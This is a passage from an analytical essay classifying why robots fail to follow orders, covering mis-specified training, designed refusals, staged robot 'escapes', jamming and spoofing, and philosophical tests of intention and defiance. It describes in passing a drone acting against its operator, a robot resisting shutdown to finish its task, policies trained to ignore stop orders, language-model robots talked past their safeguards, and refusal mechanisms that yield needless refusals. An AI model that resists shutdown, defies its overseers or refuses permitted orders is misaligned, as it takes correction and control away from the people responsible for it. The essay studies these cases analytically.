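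The imaginary drone also registers the operator's decisions and acts to prevent them for the sake of its task, so its behaviour may count as defiance too. Both labels can apply because mis-specification explains how the drone came to have a harmful goal, while defiance concerns how it treated an order that conflicted with that goal.

### What counts as the specification of a learned policy

The drone had explicit points, but many newer robots learn from recordings of people carrying out tasks. A vision-language-action model, for example, produces movements from camera images and a written instruction. Its designers may never have written down what it should do in each situation, so its specification could be the reward or other training objective, the training data, or whatever they had in mind.

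A robot may not do what was wanted because its policy can do well in training without learning the intended task. *PerturBot* (Liu, Sima and colleagues, 2026) describes policies in which a familiar noun triggers the action that accompanied it in training, even when the verb has changed. A gripper may also lift after closing on nothing. More demonstrations of the same kind can raise the success rate without removing these shortcuts. According to *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), extra data helps only when it introduces the relevant variation.

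*APT* (2026) shows mathematically why training can permit a robot to ignore its instructions. Let v be the camera image, ℓ the instruction and a the action. H measures uncertainty, so H(ℓ | v) is how uncertain the instruction remains once the image is known. The most that the instruction can add to the prediction of the action is

H(a | v) − H(a | v, ℓ) ≤ H(ℓ | v) ≤ ε.

The best policy that uses only images has a training loss (the measure of error that training reduces) at most ε higher than the best policy that also uses the words, and ε is small when each scene nearly always comes with the same instruction. Suppose that when a parcel is in view, the instruction in a delivery robot's recordings is "pick up the parcel" 19 times in 20 and "go round the parcel" the other time. Ignoring the words then raises the loss by at most about 0.29 bits per decision. With an even split, the limit would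 be 1 bit. *APT* also argues that training tends towards the image-only policy because it is simpler.

*LangForce* (2026) reports a similar pattern. A policy trained without instructions reached a loss of 0.13, compared with 0.08 for one that received them, but its success rate was close to 0% in simulated scenes that looked different from its training data. The unfamiliar images, rather than the missing instructions, may have caused some of that failure. *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (2026) measures how well a policy carries out a movement separately from whether it follows the instruction, because a robot can succeed by relying on where objects usually stand. Much of this research uses robot arms, but the reasoning in *APT* does not depend on the kind of robot.

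The choice of specification changes the verdict in several of the invented cases:

| Behaviour | S is the reward or objective | S is the training data | S is the designers' intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol robot shuttles between two corners, as it did in training | Mis-specified | Mis-specified | Malfunction |
| Patrol robot goes to the gate after the dock has moved | Malfunction | Mis-specified | Malfunction |
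| Delivery robot picks up a parcel it was told to go round | Probably mis-specified | Malfunction | Malfunction |
| Patrol robot misses the dock in the yard where it trained | Malfunction | Malfunction | Malfunction |

The parcel case is only "probably" mis-specified because an objective ranks behaviours without dividing them into allowed and forbidden ones, so someone has to decide what score is good enough. The recordings, by contrast, include the correct response to "go round the parcel", so a robot that picks the parcel up departs from them.

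If the designers' intention defines S, and the designers and users want the same thing, then S is identical to W. Every unwanted behaviour then counts as a malfunction, and the category of mis-specification disappears. Defining S by the training data has nearly the opposite problem, because the data is compatible with almost anything the robot might do in conditions it does not cover. The reward does extend to new conditions, but if it defines S, a robot running exactly the policy that training produced starts to malfunction when somebody moves its dock.

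A workable compromise is to treat the reward and the training conditions together as the specification. If a policy did well in the conditions its training covered, and is still running as trained, its failures in new conditions are mis-specified behaviour. If it did badly even in the training conditions, or if a corrupted file has since changed it, the robot has malfunctioned. The failure with the moved dock is then mis-specified behaviour, while missing the dock in the original yard is a malfunction. The parcel case remains borderline because it depends on whether one recording in 20 is enough for the training to have covered the instruction.

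The designers' intention still matters for deciding what to test. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) trains a simulated four-legged robot to navigate and aims for the smallest gap between performance in training conditions and outside them, but the designers must still choose which outside conditions matter. A similar difficulty arises when a robot learns its reward from people. *GIFT* (2026) warns that such a reward may give arbitrary or misleading scores in situations the training did not cover.

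Laws can supply parts of a specification that the makers never wrote. Cruise's software used a learned model to predict where people would go. Shortly before the October accident, it predicted that the woman would be out of the car's lane by the time the car arrived, and the car sped up by 8 mph while she was crossing that lane. The prediction was correct, but Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to slow down for pedestrians in a crosswalk. If S includes that law, the car may have been outside its specification before the Nissan hit her, although none of its parts had failed. After two crash reports and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks, NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, investigated whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians.

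## Non-compliance that a person intended: designed refusals, hidden operators and interference

A guard tells the patrol robot to drive out through the gate, and it stays where it is, although no part has failed and the program matches its requirements. The designers may have programmed the robot to decline such orders, or an intruder may have changed whose orders it accepts. In either case, a person intended the non-compliance. The intention would be the robot's own only if the robot had chosen not to comply in order to serve its task or a goal of its own.

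### Conditions for accepting an order

Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, list five conditions that must hold before a robot accepts an order:

1. Knowledge: the robot knows how to do what the order asks.
2. Capacity: it is physically able to do it.
3. Goal priority and timing: it can do it now.
4. Social role and obligation: its relationship to the speaker obliges it to do it.
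5. Normative permissibility: doing it violates none of the robot's principles.

Without knowledge or capacity, the robot could not have complied anyway. Role and permissibility are different, because they can rule out an order that the robot is perfectly able to carry out. Briggs and Scheutz combine them in one rule:

obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ)

Robot α adopts φ as a goal if it has an obligation to do φ and no permission not to do φ. An order from a supervisor creates an obligation, except for certain goals that only an "administrator" can set. If φ might harm anyone, including the robot, the robot has permission not to do φ.

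A demonstration of the rule used a Nao, a small humanoid robot, standing at the edge of a surface. It sat down and stood up when told to. When the experimenter told it to walk forward, its walking routine began with a sonar reading, which showed no support ahead, so the robot declined. The program had now stored the missing support as a fact, so the repeated order failed the permissibility condition before the walking routine could start. The experimenter then promised to catch the robot. The safety rule allows exceptions, and the robot now accepted the order and walked forward. The published rules do not check whether the speaker is able or willing to keep such a promise.

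The same conditions apply to the guard's order to the patrol robot. The robot has a routine for driving to a point outside the gate, so it has the knowledge. Its battery and wheels work, so it has the capacity. It is halfway round a patrol, but the guard's orders take priority over patrols. However, the designers let only the site manager change the robot's area. The guard is a supervisor, so the order fails the role condition and the robot stays in the yard. If the manager gives the order, it passes that condition but may still fail on permissibility, for instance while a van is reversing across the gateway. Once the van has gone, the manager's order passes all five conditions.

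The guard may not want this refusal, but the robot's makers and owner do, and the specification requires it. It is a designed refusal.

A designed refusal can also be mistaken. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 orders would be dangerous. The robot's sensors detect 9 of those 10 and raise a false alarm for 2% of the 990 safe orders, or about 20. The robot will refuse about 29 orders, and roughly two-thirds of the refusals will be needless, although the refusal program worked correctly every time. The designers may still be right to accept this. If obeying a dangerous order does 100 times as much harm as refusing a safe one, refusal is the better choice whenever the chance of danger exceeds about 1%. After an alarm, that chance is 9 in 29, or about 31%.

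### Intelligent disobedience

Guide dogs learn to disobey orders that would endanger their handler, such as stepping forward when a car is coming. Trainers call this intelligent disobedience. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) applies the idea to machines, using a five-step model that Mirsky and Peter Stone had developed for guide robots. The robot has a standing objective, to keep its handler safe, and a local one, such as reaching a pharmacy. It infers the route the handler has in mind and checks it against both objectives. If it finds a conflict, it mediates by suggesting another route, asking a question or, if necessary, overriding the order.

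The main difference from Briggs and Scheutz's conditions is that the robot evaluates a plan and not just the next order. A handler's order to turn left could be safe in itself and pass all five conditions, but lead to a crossing that the handler cannot safely use. A robot that has inferred the route can propose a different one before they reach the crossing. But it can also infer the wrong route and object to a plan the handler never had.

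Mirsky describes how disobedience might look at six levels of autonomy. At level 0, a factory arm that stops because of a faulty motor only seems to disobey. At level 2, a robot vacuum refuses to keep cleaning because a small animal is in its path. A level 3 machine can temporarily take control from a person, as a guide dog does when it pulls its handler away from an obstacle. At level 4, a warehouse robot breaks through its fence to carry explosives away from a fire. At level 5, a robot would reject its mission altogether. Mirsky found disobedience at levels 4 and 5 uncommon in existing systems.

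The warehouse robot is the hardest of these to classify because it leaves its bounds. If the designers programmed an exception for fires, the actual limit was "stay inside unless there is a fire", and the robot followed its specification. If they programmed only the fence and a general aim of preventing harm, the robot worked out the exception itself. In that case, leaving was not a designed refusal, because the designers never decided to allow it.

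Mirsky argues that a machine can genuinely disobey its user even if its developers programmed it to, although some people object that this is not true disobedience. Mirsky is right that it is genuine from the user's point of view, since the same act can violate the user's order and follow the designers' rule. But such disobedience is no evidence that a robot has purposes its designers did not give it.

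Alexandra Coman and David Aha use a broader term, "rebel agents", for artificial agents that can oppose the goals or plans people assign to them, or the behaviour and attitudes of others. The term covers a robot that declines an unsafe order and one that objects to how a person is treating somebody else. Coman and Aha mean an ability that designers might add on purpose, for safety or ethical reasons among others. Mirsky also cites them for cases in which an agent looks rebellious because it has misinterpreted an instruction. Those cases belong with malfunction or mis-specification.

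### Whether a robot that can refuse is harder to stop

One worry about designed refusals is that a robot that can refuse "walk forward" might also refuse "stop". IEEE Spectrum's *Researchers Teaching Robots How to Best Reject Orders from Humans* asks whether such work sets a dangerous precedent and answers "Sure, maybe", but considers it unrealistic to expect robots to obey everyone they meet. That is a good reason to allow some refusals, but it does not address a robot's refusal to stop.

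The worry that a robot able to refuse orders might refuse to stop is partly justified. Briggs and Scheutz's process applies the same checks to every order, including an order to stop, unless the designers make an exception. A passer-by who shouts "stop" has no supervisory role, so the robot would have no obligation to halt. The order could also fail the permissibility condition if the robot calculated that halting might harm someone.

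However, a Nao that wrongly refuses to walk forward wastes a little time, while a heavy robot that wrongly refuses to stop may run somebody over. Designers can apply the role and permissibility conditions to orders to move and exempt orders to stop, preferably by sending stop orders through a channel that the planner cannot block. The ability to refuse then makes the robot no harder to stop. Designers also need to define "stop" carefully where standing still is dangerous. For a drone, it has to mean landing or hovering, and for a guide robot halfway across a road, it may have to mean reaching the kerb.

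Mirsky proposes that human designers keep "ultimate control", including over the thresholds at which a robot acts on its own. This is sensible, but it concerns how people build the robot and doesn't help a person facing one that will not stop.

### The robot that kicked a child

People design refusals into a robot long before an incident, but other robots have a person controlling them at the time, whom onlookers may not notice. On 1 June 2026, a humanoid robot in a blue wig kicked a boy in the stomach while performing martial arts at an amusement park in Urumqi, in China's Xinjiang region. The news outlet Shanghai Daily posted about it on X two days later. BAQ.kz's *Робот-аниматор пнул мальчика на глазах у посетителей парка в Китае* reproduces the post, which reports that the boy was not seriously hurt and that his mother found the staff slow to react. The post does not mention who was controlling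 the robot. NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* treats the incident as raising questions about liability for "autonomous robots".

林's *有片｜新疆男童遭機械人踢中捂腹蹲地*, which draws on the Chinese newspaper Dahe Daily, reports that one of the boy's parents, however, said the person in charge of the park was operating the robot. Liberty Times' *中國兒童節驚魂！機器人武術表演「飛踢」 男童蜷縮倒地畫面曝光* (2026) repeats this as fact, but the park does not seem to have confirmed it. Sing Tao Headline's *宇树科技︱机械人新疆「卖武」失手 Side Kick踢低男童︱有片* (2026) reports that somebody at the park hung up when Dahe Daily telephoned, and that two city offices said the responsible official was busy. The park did post a video of the robot wearing a sign that apologised and blamed its "master", Zhang Sanfeng, a legendary martial artist. The joke presented the robot as the culprit and did not mention any human operator.

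"Operating" could mean steering the robot step by step or pressing a button that starts a stored routine. Either way, a person probably commanded the kick without meaning it to hit anyone. Sing Tao Headline describes the robot moving steadily forward as it punched and kicked. A routine that moves the robot forward like this can bring a kick into the audience without anyone aiming it there. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* notes that there were no clear barriers and that the exact cause remains unknown. The cause could therefore still be a malfunction, such as a delay on the operator link that made the kick come late. But none of these accounts mentions an order that the robot disobeyed.

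The case also shows that records of an algorithm's decisions may not be enough for an investigation. TVB News' *China robot attack on a boy mid-show, and HK's LegCo discussion* (2026) reports that Wong Kam-fai, a Hong Kong legislator, asked whether the government would require developers to keep such records. If the park's manager decided when the robot should kick, the records would omit the most important decision, and an investigator would also need the commands that the manager sent.

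### Staged escapes and attacks

Sometimes a person wants the robot to look out of control. A video that spread in the summer of 2026 seemed to show a Unitree humanoid attacking someone in China. Sina News' *宇树机器人在中国“失控打人”？* (2026) reports that an Indonesian marketing team admitted planning and filming the scene with the robot, an online celebrity called Joko. If Joko moved as the team directed, its behaviour was within its specification and matched what its users wanted, and only the audience misunderstood it.

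In most suspected stunts, nobody has admitted to staging the event. In June 2016 a robot called Promobot IR77 left its maker's premises in Perm, Russia. Live Science's *Artificially Intelligent Russian Robot Makes a Run for It … Again* reports the company's explanation that engineers were testing a positioning system for avoiding collisions and someone left a gate open. The robot travelled about 50 metres, lost power and blocked a lane of traffic for about 40 minutes. A week earlier, the company had announced plans to present a new model that autumn.

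BGR's *That Runaway Russian Robot Was Probably A PR Stunt* makes the case that the incident was a stunt, but acknowledges that none of its evidence is proof. For *Is the Internet's Favorite Robot a Fraud?*, Atlas Obscura put several of the allegations to the founder, Aleksei Iuzhakov, who denied staging anything.

- The robot's screen was on, although its battery was supposedly dead. Iuzhakov answered that the screen and the motor had separate batteries. This is quite possible, and an examination of the robot could have settled it.
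- The route had kerbs of an inch or two, or roughly 2.5 to 5 centimetres, while earlier videos showed the robot only on smooth floors. Iuzhakov said that it could climb 4 centimetres, which would cover all but the highest of these.
- Nobody noticed a robot leaving at about one mile per hour. This is weaker than it sounds, because at that speed it would cover 50 metres in under two minutes.
- The company had removed the data that shows when and with what camera someone took a photograph, which it had not done for earlier posts. Iuzhakov said that the data was lost during uploading, but this does not explain why the earlier photographs kept theirs.

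The company's later conduct adds to the suspicion. It sent journalists emails about public appeals to spare the robot, and then a video in which the robot interrupts people watching the Olympics with a speech about human arrogance. A publicity stunt is a reasonable guess, though a company could also exploit a genuine accident.

The Calvert Journal's *This freedom loving robot keeps trying to escape a Russian lab* reports a second escape and quotes the claim that most suggests a robot with a will. The co-founder Oleg Kivokurtsev said that the team had rewritten the robot's memory twice and it still persistently moved towards the exit. Taken at face value, this is evidence against a learned wish to leave, since rewriting the memory should have removed anything the robot had learned and stored there. The cause would more likely be something the team did not change or had loaded again, such as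 a faulty sensor or the same wrong map. Rewriting the memory would also not have stopped a person from steering the robot by remote control. Even if the company's account is entirely true, it describes a robot driving through an open gate and mentions no order to stay inside that the robot had registered.

In November 2024, a video from a robot showroom in Shanghai reached a large audience. In it, a small robot called Erbai asks the larger robots whether they are working overtime. One replies that it never gets off work and has no home. Erbai invites it home, and 12 robots end up following Erbai. Feng's *Video of a robot leading a mass escape stokes laughs and fears* attributes Erbai to the start-up Hangzhou Erbai Intelligent Technology.

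Deccan Herald's *AI robot kidnaps 12 bots from showroom in China* (2024) reports that the Shanghai company confirmed the "kidnapping" and said Erbai had gained access to its robots' internal operating protocol and permissions. Erbai's manufacturer said the scene was a staged test in which its staff had ordered Erbai to persuade the other robots to follow. It said the conversation took place in real time and the staff had not expected Erbai to succeed. Soha's *Robot tí hon "dụ" 12 robot lớn bỏ trốn* adds that the showroom's owner had agreed to the test and that the fact-checking site Snopes could not confirm the story.

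If the companies' statements are true, Erbai did what its staff had told it to do. The larger robots may also have been obeying commands, since access to their operating protocol could have let Erbai control their movements. In that case, the conversation might have had no effect on where they went. Repeating the conversation without the access, and then using the access without the conversation, could have shown which one made the robots leave. Neither company seems to have published such a test, so the video is poor evidence that one robot can persuade others to leave.

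### Outside interference

If Erbai's makers had taken over the larger robots without the showroom's consent, the case would have been outside interference, in which someone other than the rightful operator steers, deceives or alters a robot.

In the fault taxonomy described earlier, Avizienis and colleagues separate deliberate faults from accidental ones, and malicious faults from non-malicious ones. A fault can be deliberate without being malicious. For example, a technician might disable a bumper switch because it keeps halting the robot, without realising that someone could get hurt. Malicious faults come from people who mean to do harm, either by planting harmful code in a system or by trying to break into it from outside. An outside attack needs a vulnerability, which is a fault already in the system that lets the attack take effect. An operator link that accepts commands from any sender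 has such a vulnerability. Although the attacker is responsible for the attack, the designers may be responsible for the vulnerability.

An attacker can steer a robot by sending commands over its radio link if the robot cannot tell them from the operator's. Jamming the link takes less skill, because the attacker only has to transmit enough noise on the same frequencies to drown out the operator's signal. The robot then does whatever its designers specified for a lost link. If they specified that it should halt, the jamming looks the same from outside as a broken radio.

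Attacks on positioning corrupt the robot's estimate of where it is. Satellite signals are very faint by the time they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can drown them out. It can also imitate them (spoofing), making the receiver calculate a false position. If the patrol robot relies on satellite positioning and a counterfeit signal places it 5 metres behind its true position, it will end up 4 metres outside the gate, as it did with the loose wire.

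People can also deceive a language-model robot with words. Barez (2026) reports in *AI robots can go rogue* that a research team manipulated a range of such robots into hazardous behaviour that their safeguards should have prevented. "Rogue" is misleading here, because the robots needed no hostile purpose of their own. People supplied it, and the danger came from the robots complying too readily. The Nao at the edge had a mild form of the same weakness, since it dropped its refusal after one unverified promise.

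Mirsky points out that people can exploit a robot's ability to disobey. If a robot may set aside an instruction for a good enough reason, someone can invent a reason for it to set aside a safety rule. Mirsky therefore wants a second layer of protection around the mechanism for disobedience.

The person deceiving the robot may also be its owner. Briggs and Scheutz's distinction between supervisors and administrators can help decide whether an owner who talks a robot out of its safety limits is interfering from outside. If the makers reserved changes to those limits for themselves, the owner is entitled to tell the robot where to go but not to remove the limits, so a command to remove them counts as outside interference even though the owner is otherwise the rightful operator.

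## Defiance: what it would take for a robot to disobey on purpose

Suppose nobody has tampered with the patrol robot, all its parts work, and its designers never gave it permission to leave the yard. Its battery is low, and a guard orders it to stay inside. It drives out through the gate and starts charging at a charging point 4 metres away. This may be defiance, but the order and the exit alone don't establish it.

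### Four conditions

Arnold, Briggs and Scheutz (2022), in *Only Those Who Can Obey Can Disobey*, warn against confusing behaviour that merely fails to conform with true disobedience. In the terms used here, a robot defies an instruction only if it meets four conditions:

1. Receipt: the instruction reached the robot.
2. Registration: the robot registered that the instruction applied to it at that moment.
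3. Ability: it could have complied.
4. Choice: it did something else because of a goal, either its own or its task's.

Receipt fails if a broken aerial or a jammer kept the guard's order from arriving.

A robot can store an order without registering it. In *Intentional Systems*, Daniel Dennett (1971) imagines a sheikh who owns the Encyclopaedia Britannica but knows no English. In a sense he possesses the information, but he can't use it to decide anything. Likewise, a robot can't use an order that sits unread in its radio's memory. To register the order, the robot must make it available to the part of the program that chooses actions, and recognize that it applies to this robot now. A robot that is told to stay inside now, but files this as an order for tomorrow, has not registered it.

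A robot cannot defy an order to stay if its brakes have failed, because it is unable to comply. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, likewise do not count an action as intended if it was the only one possible, as with an epileptic seizure. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, argues that a robot with a deterministic program can still have options, because options belong to the description of a system as an agent, not to the description of its circuits. Explaining why the robot left instead of staying already treats staying as an option. For practical purposes, the robot could have complied if it had a working way to stay and would have used it if the order had carried more weight.

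List's two questions about what makes the difference to an action help test whether the robot chose to leave. Would it have stayed if it had not had the goal of charging? With that goal, would it also leave on other, similar nights? If both answers are yes, the goal explains why it left.

A designed refusal can also meet all four conditions. The Nao at the edge of the surface registered the order to walk, had a working walking routine, and refused for safety reasons. But it was not defying anyone, because its designers had decided in advance that it could refuse such orders, whereas nobody had made such a decision about the patrol robot.

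### Disobedience as an end, a means or a side effect

Disobedience is an end if the robot values it for its own sake. Such a robot would do the opposite of what the guard ordered, such as leaving when told to stay. It would be strange but fairly easy to manage, since the guard could order the opposite of what they wanted.

Disobedience is a means to an end if overcoming the order is a step in the robot's plan. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that fetches coffee and resists being switched off because it has to stay on to finish the job. The imaginary drone that destroyed its operator's communication tower is another example.

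The patrol robot's disobedience is a side effect of leaving to recharge. Breaking the guard's order does not help it recharge, and it would have left even if the guard had said nothing. Ward and colleagues give the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money. He knows the fire will also destroy Alice's car, but he gains nothing from that.

Philosophers disagree about what to call such effects. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) discusses a man who is paid to pump water into a house and continues after realising that the water is poisoned. On its account, he poisons the household intentionally, although he does not intend the harm. Similarly, the patrol robot could disobey on purpose even if disobedience is not its goal, which is enough for defiance as defined here.

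The difference matters for safety because a robot that has to overcome orders to reach its goal has a reason to interfere with the radio, the stop button or the guard. If it disobeys as a side effect, it will probably stay in the yard once somebody puts a charging point there.

### Three stances

Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what a system will do, which he calls stances. His main example is a chess-playing computer.

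- From the physical stance, one predicts from the machine's actual physical state and the laws of nature.
- From the design stance, one predicts from what the parts and program are for, assuming that they all work.
- From the intentional stance, one predicts from the machine's goals and information, assuming that it will do whatever is most rational given both. A player who cannot follow the computer's program can still ask what its best move would be.

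An engineer taking the design stance predicts that the patrol robot will turn round before the gate. This prediction assumes that nothing breaks, so the loose wire in the wheel counter makes it wrong. The wiring diagram shows what the wire is for, but not that it will lose contact tonight. To predict that, the engineer has to examine the wire itself, which means moving to the physical stance. Dennett notes that only this stance lets us predict a malfunction, and that people generally reserve it for breakdowns because a working computer has too many physical details to follow.

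This is truer of broken parts than of faulty programs. If the program contains the wrong wheel size, an engineer can predict the overshoot by reading the code, without examining the wiring.

Defiance would instead lead an observer to take the intentional stance, because the parts work, no rule in the program covers leaving, and the easiest way to predict the robot's route is to ask what it is trying to reach. If it is trying to reach a charging point and somebody moves that point 10 metres east, the robot should go east. But a correct prediction does not rule out a simpler mechanism, since a robot that steers towards light would also go east if the charging point had a lamp on it.

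According to Dennett, the same person can take the intentional stance towards a computer when competing against it, the design stance when redesigning it and the physical stance when repairing it. He does not think that adopting a stance reveals what a machine is really like. List goes further and treats the success of intentional explanations as evidence that a system really is an agent, much as the success of explanations that mention gravity is evidence for gravity.

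### What Anscombe and Bratman require of intention

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe held that intentional actions are those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. In that sense, a positive answer "gives a reason for acting" (Anscombe, quoted in Frey 2023). A person can also reject the question by answering "I didn't know I was doing that", an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe*. The robot with the loose wire is a similar case, because its position estimate placed it inside the yard throughout.

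Anscombe also imagined a man who shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the list has butter on it and the man buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did. If he buys margarine and the detective writes "butter", the mistake is in the record. A robot's planned route is like the list, and its position log is like the detective's record. If the robot's true path departs from the planned route, something probably went wrong in carrying out the plan. If the path matches the route, and the route breaks an order the robot had registered, the violation came from the planner. Defiance would require this, but a planner using a wrong map could produce the same result.

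Anscombe also requires that people who act intentionally know what they are doing without having to watch themselves do it. This requirement is harder for a robot to meet. A route that the planner computes before the robot moves is at best a rough counterpart to such knowledge. A robot with a language model can answer "Why?" fluently, but it may have composed the answer after acting, and the answer may have nothing to do with what caused the action.

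For Michael Bratman, an intention is a kind of plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that someone who intends to do something is committed to it, tends not to reconsider, and works out how to do it. A robot with such a plan to reach the charging point would look for another way out if it found the gate shut. Such a plan would be good evidence of a goal, but requiring one would be too strict, because a robot that recalculates its best action ten times a second could pursue the charging point steadily without committing to a plan.

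A goal can also cause an action in the wrong way. The same encyclopedia gives the example of someone who intends to shake as a signal to a confederate, and becomes so nervous about it that they shake involuntarily. Suppose the patrol robot spends so much computing time finding a route to the charging point that its steering program misses a deadline, and it rolls out through the gate. Its goal caused the exit, but this is a malfunction because the robot did not choose to leave.

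### Two formal tests of intention

Two related definitions turn these ideas into tests. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner start with an agent that has beliefs about what its actions cause, expressed as probabilities, and a utility for each possible result. Roughly, the agent intends to affect an outcome if it would lose its reason to act once that outcome was settled anyway. Let a be the action it takes, a′ an alternative such as doing nothing, O a set of outcomes, and EU expected utility. The test is whether, for the best available a′,

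EU(a) ≤ EU(a′, with O fixed as a would have left it).

O must also be minimal, meaning that no smaller set passes the test. This excludes side effects that only accompany the real reason. The test uses sets because an agent may have two reasons and keep acting when only one of them is settled.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add that the result the agent intends must be the best of those it considers possible. Ward and colleagues show that this condition can misidentify what an agent intends, using the example of a recommendation algorithm that scores whenever a user keeps watching. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app on, which is the best result for the algorithm but one it cannot influence. The condition implies that the algorithm intends only this result.

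Ward and colleagues therefore fix outcomes only in particular circumstances. Let π be the agent's policy, π′ an alternative, Y a set of outcomes, and w the circumstances in which Y is fixed. The agent intends the outcomes in Y, in circumstances w, if

EU(π) ≤ EU(π′, with Y fixed in w as π would have left it),

and no smaller Y or w will do. The sleeping user drops out, because the algorithm's choice makes no difference there.

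The patrol robot can either drive to the charging point or stay where it is. Suppose its program gives 10 points for a full battery and deducts 1 for the drive and 2 for breaking an order, no matter how the robot ends up outside. Driving out then scores 7 and staying scores 0. The table shows what staying would score if something were guaranteed in advance.

| Guaranteed even if the robot does not drive | Value of not driving | Did the robot intend it? |
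|---|---|---|
| A full battery | 10 | Yes |
| Being at the charging point, because someone carries it there | 8 | Yes |
| Breaking the order | −2 | No |

The robot drove out of the yard to charge, since it would have stayed if its battery had already been full. It also intended to be at the charging point, as a means of charging. It did not intend to break the order, since a guarantee that the order would be broken anyway would not have given it a reason to stay. It still defied the guard, because the deduction of 2 shows that the order was factored into the decision, and a deduction of more than 9 would have kept the robot in the yard.

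Whether the robot intended to break the order depends on how the model defines its variables. If a single variable covered both being outside and breaking the order, breaking the order would count as intended. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find the same dependence in a case where a bystander diverts a trolley that is about to kill five people onto a loop, where it hits one man and stops. The bystander intended only the collision if the model treats the collision and the man's death separately, but intended the death too if the model treats them as one event.

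In practice, nobody can look up most robots' utilities, so Ward and colleagues propose a behavioural version, in which you secure the outcome and see whether the agent changes what it does. For the patrol robot, this could mean charging it fully before its shift. If it still drives out, charging was not a sufficient reason for leaving. If it stays, it may have been leaving to charge, or low voltage may have been causing a steering fault that the full battery fixed.

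They prove that the behavioural and utility-based tests agree for an agent that makes the best choice under every change and switches only when it gains by switching. Few robots choose that well. A change made for the behavioural test can also have unintended effects, as happened when they tried it on OpenAI's GPT-4. The model translated instructions for making an explosive, then refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. It is more plausible that the extra sentence helped it detect what the text was about or made it more cautious.

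### Four machines

The behavioural test is so lenient that a thermostat passes it. If somebody warms the room with a stove, the thermostat switches the boiler off, so it seems to intend a warm room. But it cannot defy a person who turns down the dial, because the dial sets its only goal and it has no other goal that could conflict with the order. If the boiler keeps running, the cause is probably a malfunction, such as a stuck contact.

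In January 2022 a robot vacuum cleaner left a Travelodge hotel in Cambridge. *Robot vacuum cleaner escapes Cambridge hotel* (Tidman, 2022) reports that it was found under a hedge the next day and that a staff member joked that it "ran for its life". Travelodge (2022) blamed a "technical glitch", but the same announcement jokes that another of its vacuums took a wrong turn at Gatwick and ended up in Spain. Neither account mentions an order to stay inside or come back, so there is no evidence that the vacuum received an order, let alone disobeyed one. It may have malfunctioned, or it may have worked correctly and gone through an open door while cleaning.

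A walking robot that learned from rewards is harder to judge. Suppose it earns 1 point for each second it walks and loses half a point for each second it keeps walking after an order to stop. After the order, walking still earns a net half point per second and standing earns nothing, so training will tend to produce a robot that ignores the order. The reward is mis-specified. Whether the robot is also defiant depends on what it learned. It may have learned to disregard the stop signal altogether, in which case registration fails, or it may have picked up a habit of walking that serves no goal.

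Ward and colleagues discuss a comparable case from CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the far right during training. When researchers put the coin in front of the trained agent, it kept going right, so getting the coin was not its reason for running. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, did change course to get them. Similarly, a walking robot that keeps marching against a wall is acting out of habit more than trying to reach a destination.

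A language-model robot has the best chance of meeting all four conditions. For example, a robot might be assigned to deliver a parcel across the road and then be told by a guard to stay in the yard. It receives the order as text, can compare it with the task, and has standing still among its available skills. If it leaves in order to deliver the parcel, it has defied the guard. But if it took "yard" to include the pavement, or the order was no longer in its context after a long conversation, it did not register what the guard meant.

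A single exit would prove little, because these models' outputs are usually partly random. If the robot left in 18 of 20 trials with a parcel and 1 of 20 without one, the parcel would clearly be affecting whether it left.

### The argument that no present robot can defy anyone

A sceptic can argue that all this talk of choice is only a figure of speech:

1. Defiance requires intention.
2. Intention requires beliefs and goals.
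3. No present robot has beliefs or goals.
4. Therefore, no present robot can defy anyone.

Defiance seems to require an intention, though not an intention to disobey. The sceptic can accept that the patrol robot defies the guard without intending to disobey, and still hold that it must intend something, such as charging its battery, because otherwise its exit is mere movement.

The link between intention and beliefs is more open to dispute. Anscombe located intention in the order of what someone does, rather than in a mental state. For example, a man moves his arm because he is pumping, and pumps because he is filling a cistern. A robot that turns left because it is going to the gate, and goes to the gate because it is going to charge, seems to show the same order. A sceptic can answer that Anscombe also required a kind of self-knowledge that robots lack. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of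 Philosophy distinguishes acting with that knowledge from the merely purposive behaviour of other animals, so if defiance required it, a dog could not defy its owner either.

Most of the disagreement is about whether robots have beliefs and goals. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, distinguishes intrinsic intentionality, where a state means something to the system that has it, from derived intentionality, where people supply the meaning. Someone who wrongly thinks there is a dog in the yard is mistaken, whereas a thermometer that shows the wrong temperature has only malfunctioned, because the reading means nothing to it. Keshet argues that language models are like the thermometer, because they calculate probabilities for the next piece of text and select from them, which does not amount to committing to anything. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026)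 also finds no strong evidence that AI systems have the intentionality or agency that people attribute to them.

List uses less demanding definitions, in which a belief represents how things are and a desire represents a state to bring about. Training a model to predict text may well produce such representations, since an accurate picture of the world helps with prediction. List cites Levinstein and Herrmann, who consider this largely an empirical question, and Gurnee and Tegmark, who found parts of language models that reliably encode places and dates. List answers the objection that a robot is only running an algorithm by comparing it to a person, who is also only a collection of cells at one level of description but still wants things.

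Keshet could accept that these representations exist and still deny that they mean anything to the machine. Keshet also argues that models trained on text alone have no contact with what their words refer to, and that adding images has been only a limited help. This second argument seems weaker against robots than against chatbots. The patrol robot's position estimate steers its wheels whether or not anybody reads it, and an estimate that is 5 metres out sends the robot to the wrong place. The designers decided what the number stands for, so the dispute about intrinsic meaning remains, but the estimate affects where the robot goes however that dispute is settled.

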